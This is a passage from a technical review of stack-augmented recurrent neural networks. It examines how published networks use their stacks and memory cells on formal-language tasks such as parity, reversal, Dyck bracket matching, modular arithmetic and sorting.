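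Apart from the markers, the network does not need to distinguish between items, so the run is good evidence of counting but not of nesting. The top value of the first stack is also a rough count, since it rises with each a, from 0.01 through 0.18, 0.32, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52 to 0.57. The controller seems to use this value. Over the same a's, the predicted probability of another a falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and because the symbol is the same each time, only the stack values can account for the change. But the steps between values shrink quickly. By n = 60, neighbouring counts would be almost indistinguishable, so exact counting at that length probably depends on the number of items on the stack.

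The run used rounded actions, and rounding changes the score greatly on some tasks. On aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, the ten-stack network scored 43.3% with its trained action weights and 100% with rounded ones.

Joulin and Mikolov also printed a run on binary addition by a network with 100 hidden units and ten stacks. It reads a sum such as `101+1=` and writes the answer backwards. By their interpretation, one stack keeps track of whether the network is reading the first number, reading the second or writing the result. Two stacks capture the first number, which the network then copies to a third. One of those two later stores the second number, the other holds the carry, and another stack stores the second number's length. A textbook machine would keep the carry and the current phase in its finite set of internal states, but on this reading the network keeps them on two of its stacks. The interpretation is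 plausible, but it is based on a displayed example. The value identified as the carry might instead track something correlated with it, and only running the network on more sums could distinguish the two.

### Fifteen tasks and one training procedure

Delétang and colleagues examined the controller's hidden states as well as the stack actions. For every task, they trained the networks for a million steps on freshly drawn input strings of 1 to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. Identical empty tokens followed the input, one for each symbol of the answer, and the network wrote its answer while reading them. The first empty token therefore marked the end of the input.

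The score is the percentage of output symbols that are correct, averaged over the test lengths. The group trained each architecture from ten random starting points at three learning rates and reported the best result, which is generous to the architecture, and counted 90% or more as success. Five of the tasks bear on how a network uses a stack:

| Task | Chance | Plain recurrent network | Stack-RNN |
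|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of 1s even? | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a binary string | 50% | 62.0% | 100% |
| Evaluate a bracketed expression modulo 5 | 20% | 41.3% | 96.1% |
| Solve a bracketed equation modulo 5 | about 20% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sort a string over five symbols | 20% | 27.9% | 78.1% |

The Stack-RNN is a plain recurrent network with a superposition stack. A version with a tape scored 100% on several tasks that the Stack-RNN failed.

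These scores measure how well a network turns one string into another, so Butoi and colleagues' objection to drawing conclusions about the Chomsky hierarchy applies to all of them. A recorded run can still show which algorithm a network used to compute the function it learned.

### Parity: four clusters where an automaton needs two states

The two-state automaton for parity switches state on every 1 and stays in the same state on every 0. Delétang and colleagues recorded the plain network's hidden states, projected them onto their first two principal components, and found four clusters.

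Four is more than an automaton needs, but a simple recurrent network can't solve parity with only two. The update equation for hidden states explains why. Before squashing, the value z of any hidden unit is a sum of one term for the current symbol, one for the previous state and a constant. Suppose the network had exactly two states, even and odd. Whatever the weights, the unit would satisfy

z(even, 0) + z(odd, 1) = z(even, 1) + z(odd, 0)

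because each side contains both states and both symbols once. The two cases on the left must lead to the even state, and the two on the right to the odd state. If the unit's value were higher in the even state than in the odd state, both terms on the left would have to exceed both terms on the right, and the sums could not be equal. The same holds if it were lower. So no unit can differ between the two states, which means they are the same state.

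The network avoids this contradiction by having two versions of "even" and two of "odd". Delétang and colleagues say that each cluster corresponds to a combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read. The two cases on the left then lead to different clusters, which both mean "even".

The paper gives another account, in which the network tracks the parity of the 0s as well as the 1s because the task is symmetrical. The two accounts differ after `0` and `00`, for instance, where the last symbol is the same but the parity of the 0s is different. The argument above also counts against the second account. A network that tracked both parities would reach "both even" by reading a 1 after an odd number of 1s and an even number of 0s, or a 0 after an even number of 1s and an odd number of 0s. It would reach "both odd" from the same two states with the symbols swapped. The sums are again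 equal, so "both even" and "both odd" would have to be one state, although they require opposite answers. If the clusters are as tight as four automaton states should be, the extra pair of states must come from the last symbol.

Extra states are common in networks trained on parity. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) found that a network with 100 hidden units first learned a separate state for nearly every training string, and that many of these states merged during further training. In their analysis, gradient descent tends to merge two nearby states only if every continuation requires the same output from both, and states reached by short strings may never merge. The trained network kept far more than two states, but standard minimisation, which combines states that no continuation can distinguish, reduced it to the two-state automaton. Redundant states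 can therefore be left over from training and need not have a purpose.

The four clusters are good evidence that the plain network behaves like a finite automaton for parity. Which automaton it is depends on how each symbol changes the state, not just on the number of clusters. In particular, it depends on whether the two clusters that mean "even" always lead to the same outputs from then on.

Delétang and colleagues' Stack-RNN did not use its stack to store anything. On an unseen string of 100 symbols, it used only no-op and pop, and its hidden states formed the same pattern as the plain network's. Because the stack stayed empty, the read vector was the same at every step and carried no information about the input. The Stack-RNN was therefore equivalent to a plain recurrent network with a constant extra input, and so, on this task, to a finite automaton.

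On this task, the split between pop and no-op is meaningless because both leave an empty stack empty. Training therefore doesn't favor either one, and a high pop probability doesn't mean that the network is removing anything. The softmax always gives push a tiny weight, so the network could in principle store information that way, but this seems unlikely because the plain network solves the task perfectly.

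### Reversal: push the input, then pop it

On string reversal, the Stack-RNN pushed at every input symbol until the first empty token, then popped until the end, which is the algorithm a pushdown automaton would use. The displayed run had 100 input symbols followed by 100 empty tokens.

The one-step lag between the stack and the output causes no problem here. At the first empty token, the controller reads the stack as it was after the last push, so the last input symbol is on top and the controller can output it. The pop at that step exposes the symbol needed at the next step.

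According to Delétang and colleagues, the controller's states on this task form clusters that depend only on the last input symbol. This is consistent with a controller that passes symbols to and from the stack and stores little itself. But during the second half of the run every input is an empty token, and the network sometimes has to output a 0 and sometimes a 1. If the output is computed from the hidden state, as in the usual design, the states within the empty-token cluster must differ according to the symbol just read from the stack. Two principal components may not show that difference.

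The controller is unlikely to be memorising the whole string in its 256 hidden units while the stack actions only look orderly. A plain network with the same number of hidden units got 62.0% of the symbols right, and a fixed-size state of limited precision would need an enormous number of distinguishable values to hold strings of every length up to 500. The hidden state could still keep a copy of the last few symbols while the stack holds the rest, which would be consistent with both the actions and the score.

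The same architecture failed to generalise to longer strings when the longest training strings had fewer than ten symbols. Delétang and colleagues suspect that those networks had learned something like a lookup table. So although a Stack-RNN can learn this algorithm, it won't necessarily do so from every set of correct examples.

The first empty token marks the middle of the string, as # does in w#wᴿ, so the network needs only the deterministic algorithm. The successful run therefore supports a fairly narrow claim about grammar. It provides no evidence about wwᴿ, where a machine has to guess where the middle is.

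### Modular arithmetic: actions that follow the brackets

Modular arithmetic comes closer to the nested structure of a grammar. The input is an expression with the digits 0 to 4, brackets, addition, subtraction and multiplication. The network outputs the expression's value modulo 5, which is the remainder after division by 5.

In the run that Delétang and colleagues plotted, the Stack-RNN pushed at opening brackets, popped at closing brackets and left the stack alone for numbers and operators. They interpret the pushed item as the result so far. A textbook machine using these actions would process `2-(1+3)` as follows:

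| Symbol read | Action | Held in the finite control afterwards | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | no-op | 2 | empty |
| `-` | no-op | 2 − | empty |
| `(` | push | nothing yet | 2 − |
| `1` | no-op | 1 | 2 − |
| `+` | no-op | 1 + | 2 − |
| `3` | no-op | 4 | 2 − |
| `)` | pop | 2 − 4 = −2, which is 3 modulo 5 | empty |

At `2-(`, the machine has to store the minus sign as well as the 2, because `2+(` would require a different calculation at the closing bracket. In `4-3*(`, two operations are pending when the bracket opens, so the pushed item has to encode both numbers and both operators. The stack must therefore contain more than "the result so far", but the action probabilities aren't enough to confirm what it contains.

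On this task the correct action depends only on the current symbol. A controller could learn to push on `(`, pop on `)` and otherwise do nothing, yet still push useless vectors. The actions are therefore evidence that the network tracks where brackets open and close. The score of 96.1% is better evidence that it stores and retrieves the right values, because that score would be very hard to reach on long expressions otherwise. The plain network scores 41.3%, well above chance, so some of the answers must be available without an unlimited stack.

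Together, the actions and the score don't show that the network can recognise correct bracketing, because all the expressions were well formed and had only one kind of bracket. The network never had to reject a string or check that an opening and a closing bracket were of the same kind, as a recogniser for Dyck-2 must.

The choice of controller made a large difference. With an LSTM controller and the same kind of stack, the best score was 61.0%. The mean over the random starts was 51.2%, compared with 75.8% for the plain controller, a smaller gap than between the best runs. Delétang and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that the LSTM's ability to count is a disadvantage here. A controller with a small, fixed set of states can learn what to do for each combination of state and stack top, but a controller whose state keeps changing as it counts meets new combinations on longer strings.

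In the equation task, one number in the expression is unknown, and the network receives the value of the whole expression only at the end. The Stack-RNN scored 56.2%, lower than the 67.8% of an LSTM with no stack. Delétang and colleagues say the task is difficult because the network has to evaluate the expression for all five possible values of the unknown and compare the results with the given value.

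A deterministic pushdown machine can still do this, as they note. If the unknown x occurs only once, the machine doesn't need five separate results, because every part of the expression that contains x equals ax + b modulo 5 for some a and b. It can carry a and b instead of a single number and push them at each opening bracket. So the low score means that the network failed to learn an algorithm that exists.

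The task itself may be part of the problem. The paper gives x = 1 as the answer to its example, −(x − 2) · (4 − 3 · (−2)) = 0. But the second bracket equals 10, which is 0 modulo 5, so every value of x solves the equation. If such equations are common in the data and only one answer counts as correct, no network could score 100%.

The group's plotted runs don't include an equation, and the score alone doesn't show where the Stack-RNN went wrong. It may have learned the bracket actions perfectly and failed at the arithmetic, or it may never have learned to use the stack.

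### Bucket sort: a mixture of push and no-op

A string of digits from 0 to 4 can be sorted by counting how often each digit occurs and then writing out that many 0s, 1s and so on. This method needs five counters but no record of the original order. An LSTM reached 99.3%. The best Stack-RNN reached 78.1%, below the 90% threshold but far above the plain network's 27.9%.

On the other tasks, the Stack-RNN usually gave one action nearly all the weight. On sorting, it mixed push and no-op throughout the input, and pop and no-op during the output. Delétang and colleagues interpret the first mixture as adding updated counters while preserving the old ones, and the second as counting them down. Once the network reached the highest digit, it relied mostly on no-op, because the rest of the output was that digit repeated and required no more counting.

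An ordinary stack can't perform half a push, so no pushdown automaton takes these actions. In DuSell and Cotterell's terms, the stack averages over every sequence of pushes and no-ops. A 40-symbol input has 2⁴⁰ such sequences. If pushes and no-ops have equal weight, the resulting stacks hold from 0 to 40 items, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 3.

The update equations show how such a blurred stack could count. If the controller pushes vₜ with weight p at each step and gives no-op the remaining weight, the sum of all the cells grows by p · vₜ. Suppose the vector for each digit has a 1 in that digit's own position and 0s elsewhere. After the whole input, the sum's entry for each of the five digits equals p times the number of times that digit appeared, regardless of order.

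The digit totals are hard to read because the controller receives only the top cell, and a pop with weight q subtracts q times that cell from the totals, whatever mixture of digits it contains. To count down the 0s before the 1s, the controller would need a way to change one digit's count without changing the others.

A rival reading puts all the counts in the top cell. With only push and no-op in use, that cell changes by the rule

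cₜ[0] = p · vₜ + (1 − p) · cₜ₋₁[0]

which closely resembles how an LSTM's gates update its cell state. The controller could read the current counts from the top, work out the new ones and choose vₜ so that the mixture equals them. The cells underneath would then matter little during the input phase, and the stack would act as a small extra hidden state.

Both methods could produce the same mixture of push and no-op, so the action plot doesn't show which one the network uses. Changing the lower stack cells partway through a run would help distinguish them, since the output should change if the network uses the first method but much less if it uses the second.

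Whatever method the Stack-RNN used to count, it was not robust to a small change in the setup. Delétang and colleagues repeated the experiment but gave the network the previous output symbol as input instead of an empty token. The network still scored 100% on reversal, but its best score on sorting fell to 52.8%.

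## What the memory cells contain

The actions in a record show when a network stores or retrieves an item, but not what the stored numbers mean. DuSell and Cotterell point out that these networks train without supervision of their stack actions, and usually nobody supplies target values for the cells either. How each network encodes items emerges during training rather than by design, so an observer has to work it out from the record.

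### Brackets stored as single numbers

The easiest codes to inspect come from the memory-augmented networks that Suzgun and colleagues trained on Dyck languages. Most of these networks had 8 hidden units and one easily plotted number per memory cell. For Dyck-2, the group generated 5,000 training strings of 2 to 50 symbols and 5,000 test strings of 52 to 100 symbols, which also contained deeper nesting. The task was again to predict the set of legal next symbols. The scores on the longer strings, over ten runs of each design, were:

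| Network | Mean | Median | Lowest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 1.39% | 1.02% | 0.28% |
| Joulin and Mikolov's stack network | 70.00% | 100% | 0% |
| Suzgun and colleagues' Stack-RNN | 99.99% | 100% | 99.96% |
| Baby-NTM | 68.73% | 99.91% | 0% |

The LSTM got about half of its training strings right, so it partly fitted the data but did not generalize. The Stack-RNN uses a superposition stack without a no-op. The Baby-NTM is a simplified neural Turing machine, which can address its memory more freely than a stack allows. Its mean combines runs that learned the language almost perfectly with runs that failed. The group's published plots come from the Baby-NTM and show what a successful run looks like. Plots of the other designs were similar, although some networks had learned more complex representations.

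### Five operations in the Baby-NTM

The Baby-NTM's memory is a row of 104 cells, slightly more than the longest string needs. The controller reads from and writes to the first cell only, and it moves the other contents with five operations. On a row of five cells containing a, b, c, d and e, they have these effects:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate right | e, a, b, c, d |
| Rotate left | b, c, d, e, a |
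| No-op | a, b, c, d, e |
| Pop right | 0, a, b, c, d |
| Pop left | b, c, d, e, 0 |

In the Dyck-2 run that Suzgun and colleagues plotted, the network used rotate right for `(`, pop right for `[`, and pop left for both closing brackets. Opening brackets therefore shifted the memory contents one cell away from the front, and closing brackets shifted them back, as in a stack.

If the memory starts out filled with zeros, the operations track only the nesting depth, so a network that predicts the right closing bracket at any depth must write different values into the cells for different types of bracket. The operations for `(` and `[` differ only in what enters the first cell, which is either the value from the far end of the row or a 0. The far end stays practically empty on strings of up to 100 symbols, so both operations shift the row and bring in roughly a 0. The closing brackets also share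 one operation.

The group also found values that correspond to no bracket. In the Dyck-2 run, a marker of about 0.45 distinguishes a memory that the network has used and emptied from one it has not used. A Dyck-3 run has similar markers, 0.22 in the first half of the string and 0.21 in the second. Suzgun and colleagues say these markers show where the used part of the memory ends at the bottom and let the network detect when only opening brackets can come next. The `$` at the bottom of a textbook stack has the same function.

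The markers differ between networks, so a value such as 0.45 has no general meaning. They also vary slightly within a run. An observer who turns cell values into symbols has to decide that 0.22 and 0.21 are the same symbol, but may treat another pair of nearby values as different symbols.

### Why a cell may describe the bracket below it

It is not enough for the Stack-RNN to store in each cell the bracket it was reading when it wrote that cell, because there is a one-step lag between the memory and the output. The same is probably true of the Baby-NTM, whose controller interacts with its memory in much the same way.

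Suppose the network has read `([` and now reads `]`. It must predict that `)` is the only closing bracket that can come next. But the controller makes this prediction before the pop, when the top cell is still the one it wrote for `[` and the cell for `(` is underneath. The hidden state could supply the missing information on a short string, but not when nesting can be arbitrarily deep, so the cell written for `[` has to carry some information about the bracket around it.

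One simple solution is to keep the innermost open bracket in the hidden state. At each opening bracket, the controller then pushes the bracket that was innermost until then. A network that did this would process `([])` as follows:

| Symbol read | Code in the top cell when read | Innermost open bracket afterwards | Memory action | Legal next symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | unused | `(` | push "bottom" | `(` `[` `)` |
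| `[` | "bottom" | `[` | push "round" | `(` `[` `]` |
| `]` | "round" | `(` | pop | `(` `[` `)` |
| `)` | "bottom" | none | pop | `(` `[` |

Here the cell written at `[` contains the code for a round bracket. An observer who labelled each cell with the symbol being read would misinterpret the code, even though the pushes and pops look like those of the textbook automaton. Each cell might instead encode both its own bracket and the one below. With two types of bracket and a bottom marker, each cell would then need six possible values instead of three.

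It is unclear from the plotted runs which code the networks learned. The first code would explain why a bottom marker is useful. It could also explain the two slightly different values in the Dyck-3 run, because the controller would write a new marker each time it opened an outermost bracket. One could test this directly by collecting the values written at `[` in many strings and grouping them by the enclosing bracket. If the values differ between groups, the cells contain information about the bracket below.

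Suzgun and colleagues warn that the memory alone does not determine the output, because the hidden state acts as a finite-state control. In the scheme above, the controller reads the same bracket and the same top cell at the second symbol of `([` and `[[`, so it must rely on its hidden state to push "round" for the first string and "square" for the second.

### When one number is too few

One-number cells worked less well on harder tasks. On Dyck-3, the Stack-RNN of Suzgun and colleagues got perfect scores in eight of ten runs, but on Dyck-6 the best score from any of the group's networks was 60.38%. The group then gave the networks five-number cells and 12 hidden units, and in 60 of 90 runs the networks got at least 99% of the test strings right. Because the cell size and the number of hidden units both changed, the larger cells may not account for all of the improvement.

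Wider cells should still help. With one number per cell, all the codes lie on a line. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum and squashes it, so its response to the cell either only rises or only falls along that line. To single out a code in the middle, the controller has to combine at least two units, one to exclude the lower codes and another to exclude the higher ones. Six types of bracket and a bottom marker need at least seven codes, and therefore six thresholds, which is a lot for a controller with 8 hidden units that also has to choose the actions. With five numbers per cell, the codes can lie in different directions, so a single unit can pick out one code.

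Palindromes were a more surprising failure. The group first used strings such as `abc#zyx`, in which the second half is the reverse of the first, written in different letters. Its networks often learned this task perfectly with one-number cells, but only three of 90 runs succeeded on plain palindromes such as `abc#cba`. With five-number cells, the networks learned plain palindromes with almost perfect accuracy.

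Suzgun and colleagues suspect that the shared letters confuse the network in the second half. A more specific explanation is that in `abc#cba` the controller has to remember whether the `#` has come, because that determines the right action for c. In `abc#zyx` the letter alone determines the action, so the network can push on a, b and c and pop on x, y and z. In a follow-up experiment, the group replaced the second half of the input with a row of `#` symbols and required the network to output the reversed string. The median run of each of their designs scored about 100%. This result fits both explanations, because the change removed both the shared letters and the need to remember the `#`.

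So a design that makes the cells easy to plot can also make the task harder to learn.

### Labelling the cells with a guessed algorithm

In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) criticised earlier work for guessing a network's strategy from a plot of a single run and stopping there. They also start with such a guess, but they turn it into explicit steps and test it. They run the network on many inputs of the same shape, take the same cell at the same step from each run, and label it with the value that the guessed algorithm would store there. They then plot the vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that similar vectors are close together. If cells with the same label form clear clusters, the guess passes the test.

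For string reversal, the hypothesis was that the stack stores each input vector in order. In the t-SNE plot, the memory cells clustered by label when the labels came from the correct input position, but the labels were scattered when they came from a wrong position. This comparison matters because t-SNE can produce clusters from many kinds of data.

The group's arithmetic task is more informative. It uses expressions without brackets, such as `8+6*3/2-4`, where `/` means the remainder after division and every intermediate result is taken modulo 10. Multiplication and remainder are done before addition and subtraction. The stack network stayed accurate on expressions with more additions and subtractions than any in training, while the other networks quickly lost accuracy.

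Across 500 expressions of this shape, the network pushed at `*` and `/` and emptied its stack at `+` and `-`. Wang and colleagues guessed that at the `*` in the example it pushes a combination of 6 and `*`, so it can compute 6 × 3 when the 3 arrives. Cells labelled according to their guessed algorithm formed clear clusters. Delétang and colleagues' arithmetic network would also need stack items that combine a number with a pending operator, although their plots of actions could not confirm that it uses them. The tasks and networks differ, so Wang and colleagues' result makes this interpretation of the arithmetic network more plausible but doesn't establish it.

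Clusters show that a cell contains certain information, but not that the controller uses it. Any other algorithm that assigned the same labels would pass the test equally well.

### A stack that follows every run at once

When a deterministic network gives weight to more than one action, its cells blend the possible results. Brian DuSell and David Chiang designed a stack that keeps these results separate, and *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* describes its current form. The stack simulates a whole pushdown automaton, whose small set of states and stack symbols is separate from the controller's hidden state.

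At each step, the controller gives a weight to every possible move of this automaton. A move depends on the automaton's current state and top symbol. It either pushes a new symbol, replaces the top symbol or pops it, and it also chooses the next state. With two states and three stack symbols, there are 84 such weights per step. A run is a sequence of moves, and its weight is the product of their weights. The read vector has one entry for each combination of a state r and a top symbol y:

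rₜ[r, y] = (total weight of runs ending in r with y on top) / (total weight of all runs)

The entries sum to one, so the reading is a probability distribution over states and top symbols.

With two states and three symbols, the automaton has up to 14 moves at each step, which makes about 5 × 10⁹¹ possible runs over 80 steps, far too many to list. The stack instead uses a dynamic programming algorithm that Bernard Lang published in 1974. Dynamic programming solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones that recur. Here, many runs share the lower part of their stacks, and that part doesn't affect what happens above it until a pop uncovers it.

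The algorithm therefore stores, for every pair of times i and t, the total weight of all sequences of stack operations that start with x on top at time i and end at time t with exactly one more symbol, y, above an untouched x. A push starts a new entry, and a replacement changes the symbol at the end of an existing one. A pop joins two sequences, one that put y on top of x by some time k, and another in which another symbol sat above y until the pop removed it. The algorithm multiplies the weights of these two sequences by the weight of the pop and sums the results over every possible k. This takes time proportional to the cube of the string's length and memory proportional to its square.

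DuSell gives an automaton for unmarked reversal, wwᴿ, that shows how the alternatives stay separate. In state 1 it pushes each symbol. If the current symbol matches the top of the stack, it can also guess that it has passed the middle, pop, and move to state 2. In state 2 it can only pop matching symbols. If every allowed move has a weight of 1, the runs on `0110` are:

| Read so far | Possible stacks, bottom to top | Reading |
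|---|---|---|
| `0` | `$ 0` in state 1 | state 1 with 0 on top: 1 |
| `01` | `$ 0 1` in state 1 | state 1 with 1 on top: 1 |
| `011` | `$ 0 1 1` in state 1, or `$ 0` in state 2 | state 1 with 1 on top: ½; state 2 with 0 on top: ½ |
| `0110` | `$ 0 1 1 0` in state 1, or `$` in state 2 | state 1 with 0 on top: ½; state 2 with `$` on top: ½ |

The weight on state 2 shows how strongly the machine's computation indicates that it has passed the middle of the string, and the weight on state 2 with `$` on top of the stack shows how strongly it indicates that the string is complete.

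The first version of the design left the states out of the reading, so the reading gave only the distribution of top symbols. On unmarked reversal, the controller lacked the information to set how much weight to put on the top symbol when predicting the next one, because the next symbol is random in the first half of the string but has to match the top of the stack in the second. In DuSell's experiments, the network came close to the best possible score only when the reading included the states and the weights did not have to sum to one.

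The stored entries describe the distribution over whole stacks, so an observer can learn more from them than the controller learns from the reading. DuSell also derives a formula for how much an earlier move contributed to an outcome. Among runs that end in a given state with a given symbol on top, the share of the total weight that comes from runs using the move equals the derivative of the logarithm of that total with respect to the logarithm of the move's weight. An observer can therefore use one gradient calculation to find which pushes and pops led to a particular reading.

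The stack may not hold the whole string. In one network that DuSell trained on marked reversal, with move weights normalised to sum to one, the controller always gave pushing less weight for the first five symbols than for the rest. He suggests that it may have been storing those five in its hidden state.

### Two hundred input symbols and three stack symbols

In a textbook machine for marked reversal, w#wᴿ, each input symbol has its own stack symbol. DuSell and Chiang tested what happens when there are far too few stack symbols for that. They increased the input alphabet from 2 to 200 symbols but kept the automaton in the stack at two states and three stack symbols. The controller was an LSTM with 20 hidden units.

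An ordinary automaton of this size cannot do the task. After ten input symbols, it has fewer than 3¹², or 531,441, possible combinations of state and stack. With 200 input symbols, it would need to distinguish about 10²³ strings of length ten to reverse them all. Yet the best of ten runs reached the lowest possible prediction error at every alphabet size. No other design in the comparison did, including a superposition stack with three-number vectors.

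The network can exceed the limit because the controller receives a whole distribution over stack symbols, and there can be more distinct distributions than symbols. For example, suppose the stack symbols are A, B and C. The controller could push them with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for one input symbol, then with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for another. If later pops don't depend on which symbol is on top, removing the second item restores exactly the first set of weights. Each level of the stack then works like a small vector whose weights identify the input symbol.

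To test whether the trained network used a code of this kind, DuSell and Chiang took their best network for an alphabet of 40 input symbols and ran it on 100 strings. They collected the reading just before each prediction in the second half of each string and projected the readings onto two principal components. Readings for the same symbol clustered together, except for some disorganised points from the first and last steps of the second half. These points did not seem to matter for prediction. On a string that repeated the pattern `0123`, a heatmap of the readings showed the same repetition.

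The usual way of interpreting a stack doesn't work here because A appears with some weight in the codes for many input symbols and doesn't correspond to any one of them. Replacing each reading with its most heavily weighted combination of state and stack symbol would leave at most six labels for 40 or 200 input symbols. The resulting record would look like a discrete stack but omit nearly everything the network had stored.

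It also makes an even split between two entries ambiguous. In the `0110` example, two weights of ½ represent two possible positions of the middle, but in the network with the large alphabet, the same weights could encode a single symbol with no uncertainty.

These two uses of the distribution may interfere. On unmarked reversal with large alphabets, no design did much better on average than a plain LSTM, although the best run of the network with two states and three stack symbols did well with 40 input symbols. DuSell and Chiang suggest that the networks could not encode the symbols as points and guess the middle of the string at the same time.

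The comparison with the superposition stack is less clear than the headline result because the experiment cannot separate two explanations for success on marked reversal. DuSell and Chiang attribute it to having more than one state, but more states also make each reading longer. All the stack designs that struggled with large alphabets returned three numbers per reading, while those that did well returned at least six. A superposition stack with six-number vectors would be a fairer comparison. On Dyck languages with many types of bracket, the three-number superposition stack did better than the network with two states and three stack symbols, so a longer reading is not always enough.

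The controller also sets new weights at every step and can base them on the previous reading, whereas a textbook automaton has fixed rules. The combined system can therefore do things that no pushdown automaton can. With three states and three stack symbols, it learned w#w, which is not a context-free language. Because the weights change, listing the moves that the simulated automaton made on one string does not give a set of rules that would work on the next string.

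DuSell and Chiang also built a version in which every stack symbol carries a vector, so the states and stack symbols can represent the alternatives while the vectors represent the stored content. On Dyck languages with large alphabets, the largest network of this kind did best. It still failed on unmarked reversal, and DuSell and Chiang point out that its nondeterminism applies only to the stack symbols, of which it had at most three. The reading also averages the vectors of all runs that end in the same state with the same symbol on top, so it still mixes the contents of alternatives that share both.

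## Networks that solve the task without using the stack as a stack

The networks in the previous section used unusual codes, but they did store items on the stack and retrieve them later. Hao and colleagues also found networks that scored well without doing this. Some used the top of the stack as an ordinary hidden state, and others apparently ignored the stack.

### Controllers with and without their own memory

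Hao and colleagues attached strength stacks to two kinds of controller. The linear controller is a single layer of weights that receives the current symbol and the read vector. It keeps no state between steps, so it can retain information only through the stack. The LSTM controller has a recurrent state of 10 numbers, so it can keep information either there or on the stack.

For each condition, the group trained ten networks on 800 input-output pairs. Training stopped after five consecutive passes through the data without a new best score on 100 other strings. The final test used 1,000 strings, most of them about twice as long as the training strings. The stack vectors had two numbers each, or six on the XOR tasks. These are the accuracies over the ten networks, in per cent:

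| Task | Controller | Stack | Median, training phase | Median, test | Range, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Linear | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.3–100.0 |
| Reversal | LSTM | Yes | 89.3 | 71.0 | 67.2–73.7 |
| Reversal | LSTM | No | 86.5 | 68.6 | 64.8–73.3 |
| Brackets | Linear | Yes | 97.0 | 80.3 | 59.9–83.2 |
| Brackets | Linear | No | 71.8 | 60.5 | 59.9–60.7 |
| Brackets | LSTM | Yes | 100.0 | 86.8 | 85.8–88.9 |
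| Brackets | LSTM | No | 100.0 | 85.8 | 83.5–88.0 |
| Delayed XOR | Linear | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0–100.0 |
| Boolean formulas | LSTM | Yes | 98.7 | 97.7 | 96.8–98.4 |
| Boolean formulas | LSTM | No | 98.5 | 97.6 | 95.3–98.4 |
| Agreement | LSTM | Yes | 98.5 | 88.8 | 82.4–91.2 |
| Agreement | LSTM | No | 98.1 | 88.2 | 83.7–90.6 |

In the agreement task, the network chooses between "has" and "have" in artificial sentences about lobsters that have other nouns between the subject and the verb. In the formula task, it evaluates Boolean formulas whose operators follow their arguments. Hao and colleagues suggest that the formulas were easy because about three quarters of the sub-formulas need little or no context.

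Adding a stack to the LSTM never raised the median test score by more than 2.4 points, so these networks probably didn't use the stack much. But we can't tell from the scores what they did with it.

### Reversal with and without an alternative to the stack

The reversal strings were random sequences of 0s and 1s, with an average length of 10 in training and 20 in testing. The linear controller pushed a copy of the input and popped it to produce the output. At least one of the ten networks stayed at chance, so even with no other memory available, training did not always produce this method.

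Hao and colleagues then added symbols that the network had to leave out of the reversed string. For the input `223030123112`, the correct output is `11100`. The linear controller learned to push only the 0s and 1s. This is stronger evidence of a stack strategy than the first run gave, because the controller stored only the symbols it would later output.

In the run that Hao and colleagues plotted, the LSTM controller pushed and popped at uniform strengths throughout. It still reversed `100111` correctly, so it must have stored the symbols somewhere other than in an orderly stack. They conclude that it relied on its recurrent state.

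The scores fit this explanation. Suppose a network remembers k of the n symbols in a string and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

½ + k/(2n)

For the LSTM with a stack, the median accuracies give k ≈ 7.9 at the average training length and k ≈ 8.4 at the average test length. Without a stack, k is about 7.4 at both lengths. These estimates are rough because the strings varied in length, but both networks behave as if they had a fixed memory of seven or eight symbols. With a working stack, k would have grown with the length of the string.

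The strength-stack equations show why uniform actions can't reverse a long string. If each pop is at least as strong as each push, the pop removes the previous vector completely and only the newest one remains. If the pushes are stronger, some of each vector stays on the stack, but newer vectors bury it and the pops never dig down to it again. With a push strength of 0.6 and a pop strength of 0.4, for example, the reading settles at

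rₜ = 0.6vₜ + 0.2vₜ₋₁ + 0.2vₜ₋₂

The controller therefore sees a fixed mixture of the last three pushed vectors, however much has accumulated underneath.

### The top of the stack as a hidden state

In the delayed XOR task, the network outputs the parity of all the symbols so far except the current one. A finite automaton can do this, so the task needs memory but no stack. The linear controller was perfect in all ten trials, on both the 12-symbol training strings and the 24-symbol test strings.

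When the controller read a 1, it pushed one of two vectors, depending on the current parity. The top of the stack therefore held a running summary of the string, which the controller replaced at each step. This is a sensible use of the only memory available, and the empty stack in Delétang and colleagues' parity network was likewise harmless.

The delay matters because a single linear layer can't compute XOR. With the delay, the network has two layers, one that produces the pushed vector and another that turns the reading into an output at the next step. When Hao and colleagues required the network to output the parity including the current symbol, the linear controller scored 51.9%, close to chance. Adding input and output buffers, which let the controller delay its output, raised the median to 96.0%. The same buffers worsened performance on reversal, where the median was 98.7% in the training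 phase but only 60.4% on longer strings.

A stack can become a hidden state in a very literal sense. If the controller pushes at full strength at every step, the reading is always the vector it has just pushed, so rₜ = vₜ. The linear controller computes that vector from the current symbol and the previous reading, which gives

vₜ = σ(W xₜ + U vₜ₋₁ + b)

where σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Apart from the choice of squashing function, this is the update rule of a simple recurrent network, with vₜ as its hidden state. The vectors further down are still in memory, but they affect nothing.

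### Predicting brackets without popping

The bracket task requires a stack in general. The network reads a string from Dyck-2 and predicts the next symbol. Hao and colleagues scored only the positions where that symbol is a closing bracket, so the network only has to choose between two bracket types, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A network with no memory can do much better than that. A closing bracket that directly follows an opening bracket must be of the same type, so a network given only the current symbol can predict it with certainty. In the training data, 43.8% of opening brackets closed immediately. Since each opening bracket has exactly one closing partner, 43.8% of scored positions are certain. At the other 56.2%, where the closing bracket follows another closing bracket, always predicting `]` is right about half the time, which adds 28.1 points for a total of 71.9%.

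The linear controller without a stack scored 71.8%, almost exactly this figure. If q is the share of brackets that close immediately, the expected score is (1 + q)/2. The median of 60.5% on the test strings would mean a q of about 21%, which is plausible because those strings were more deeply nested.

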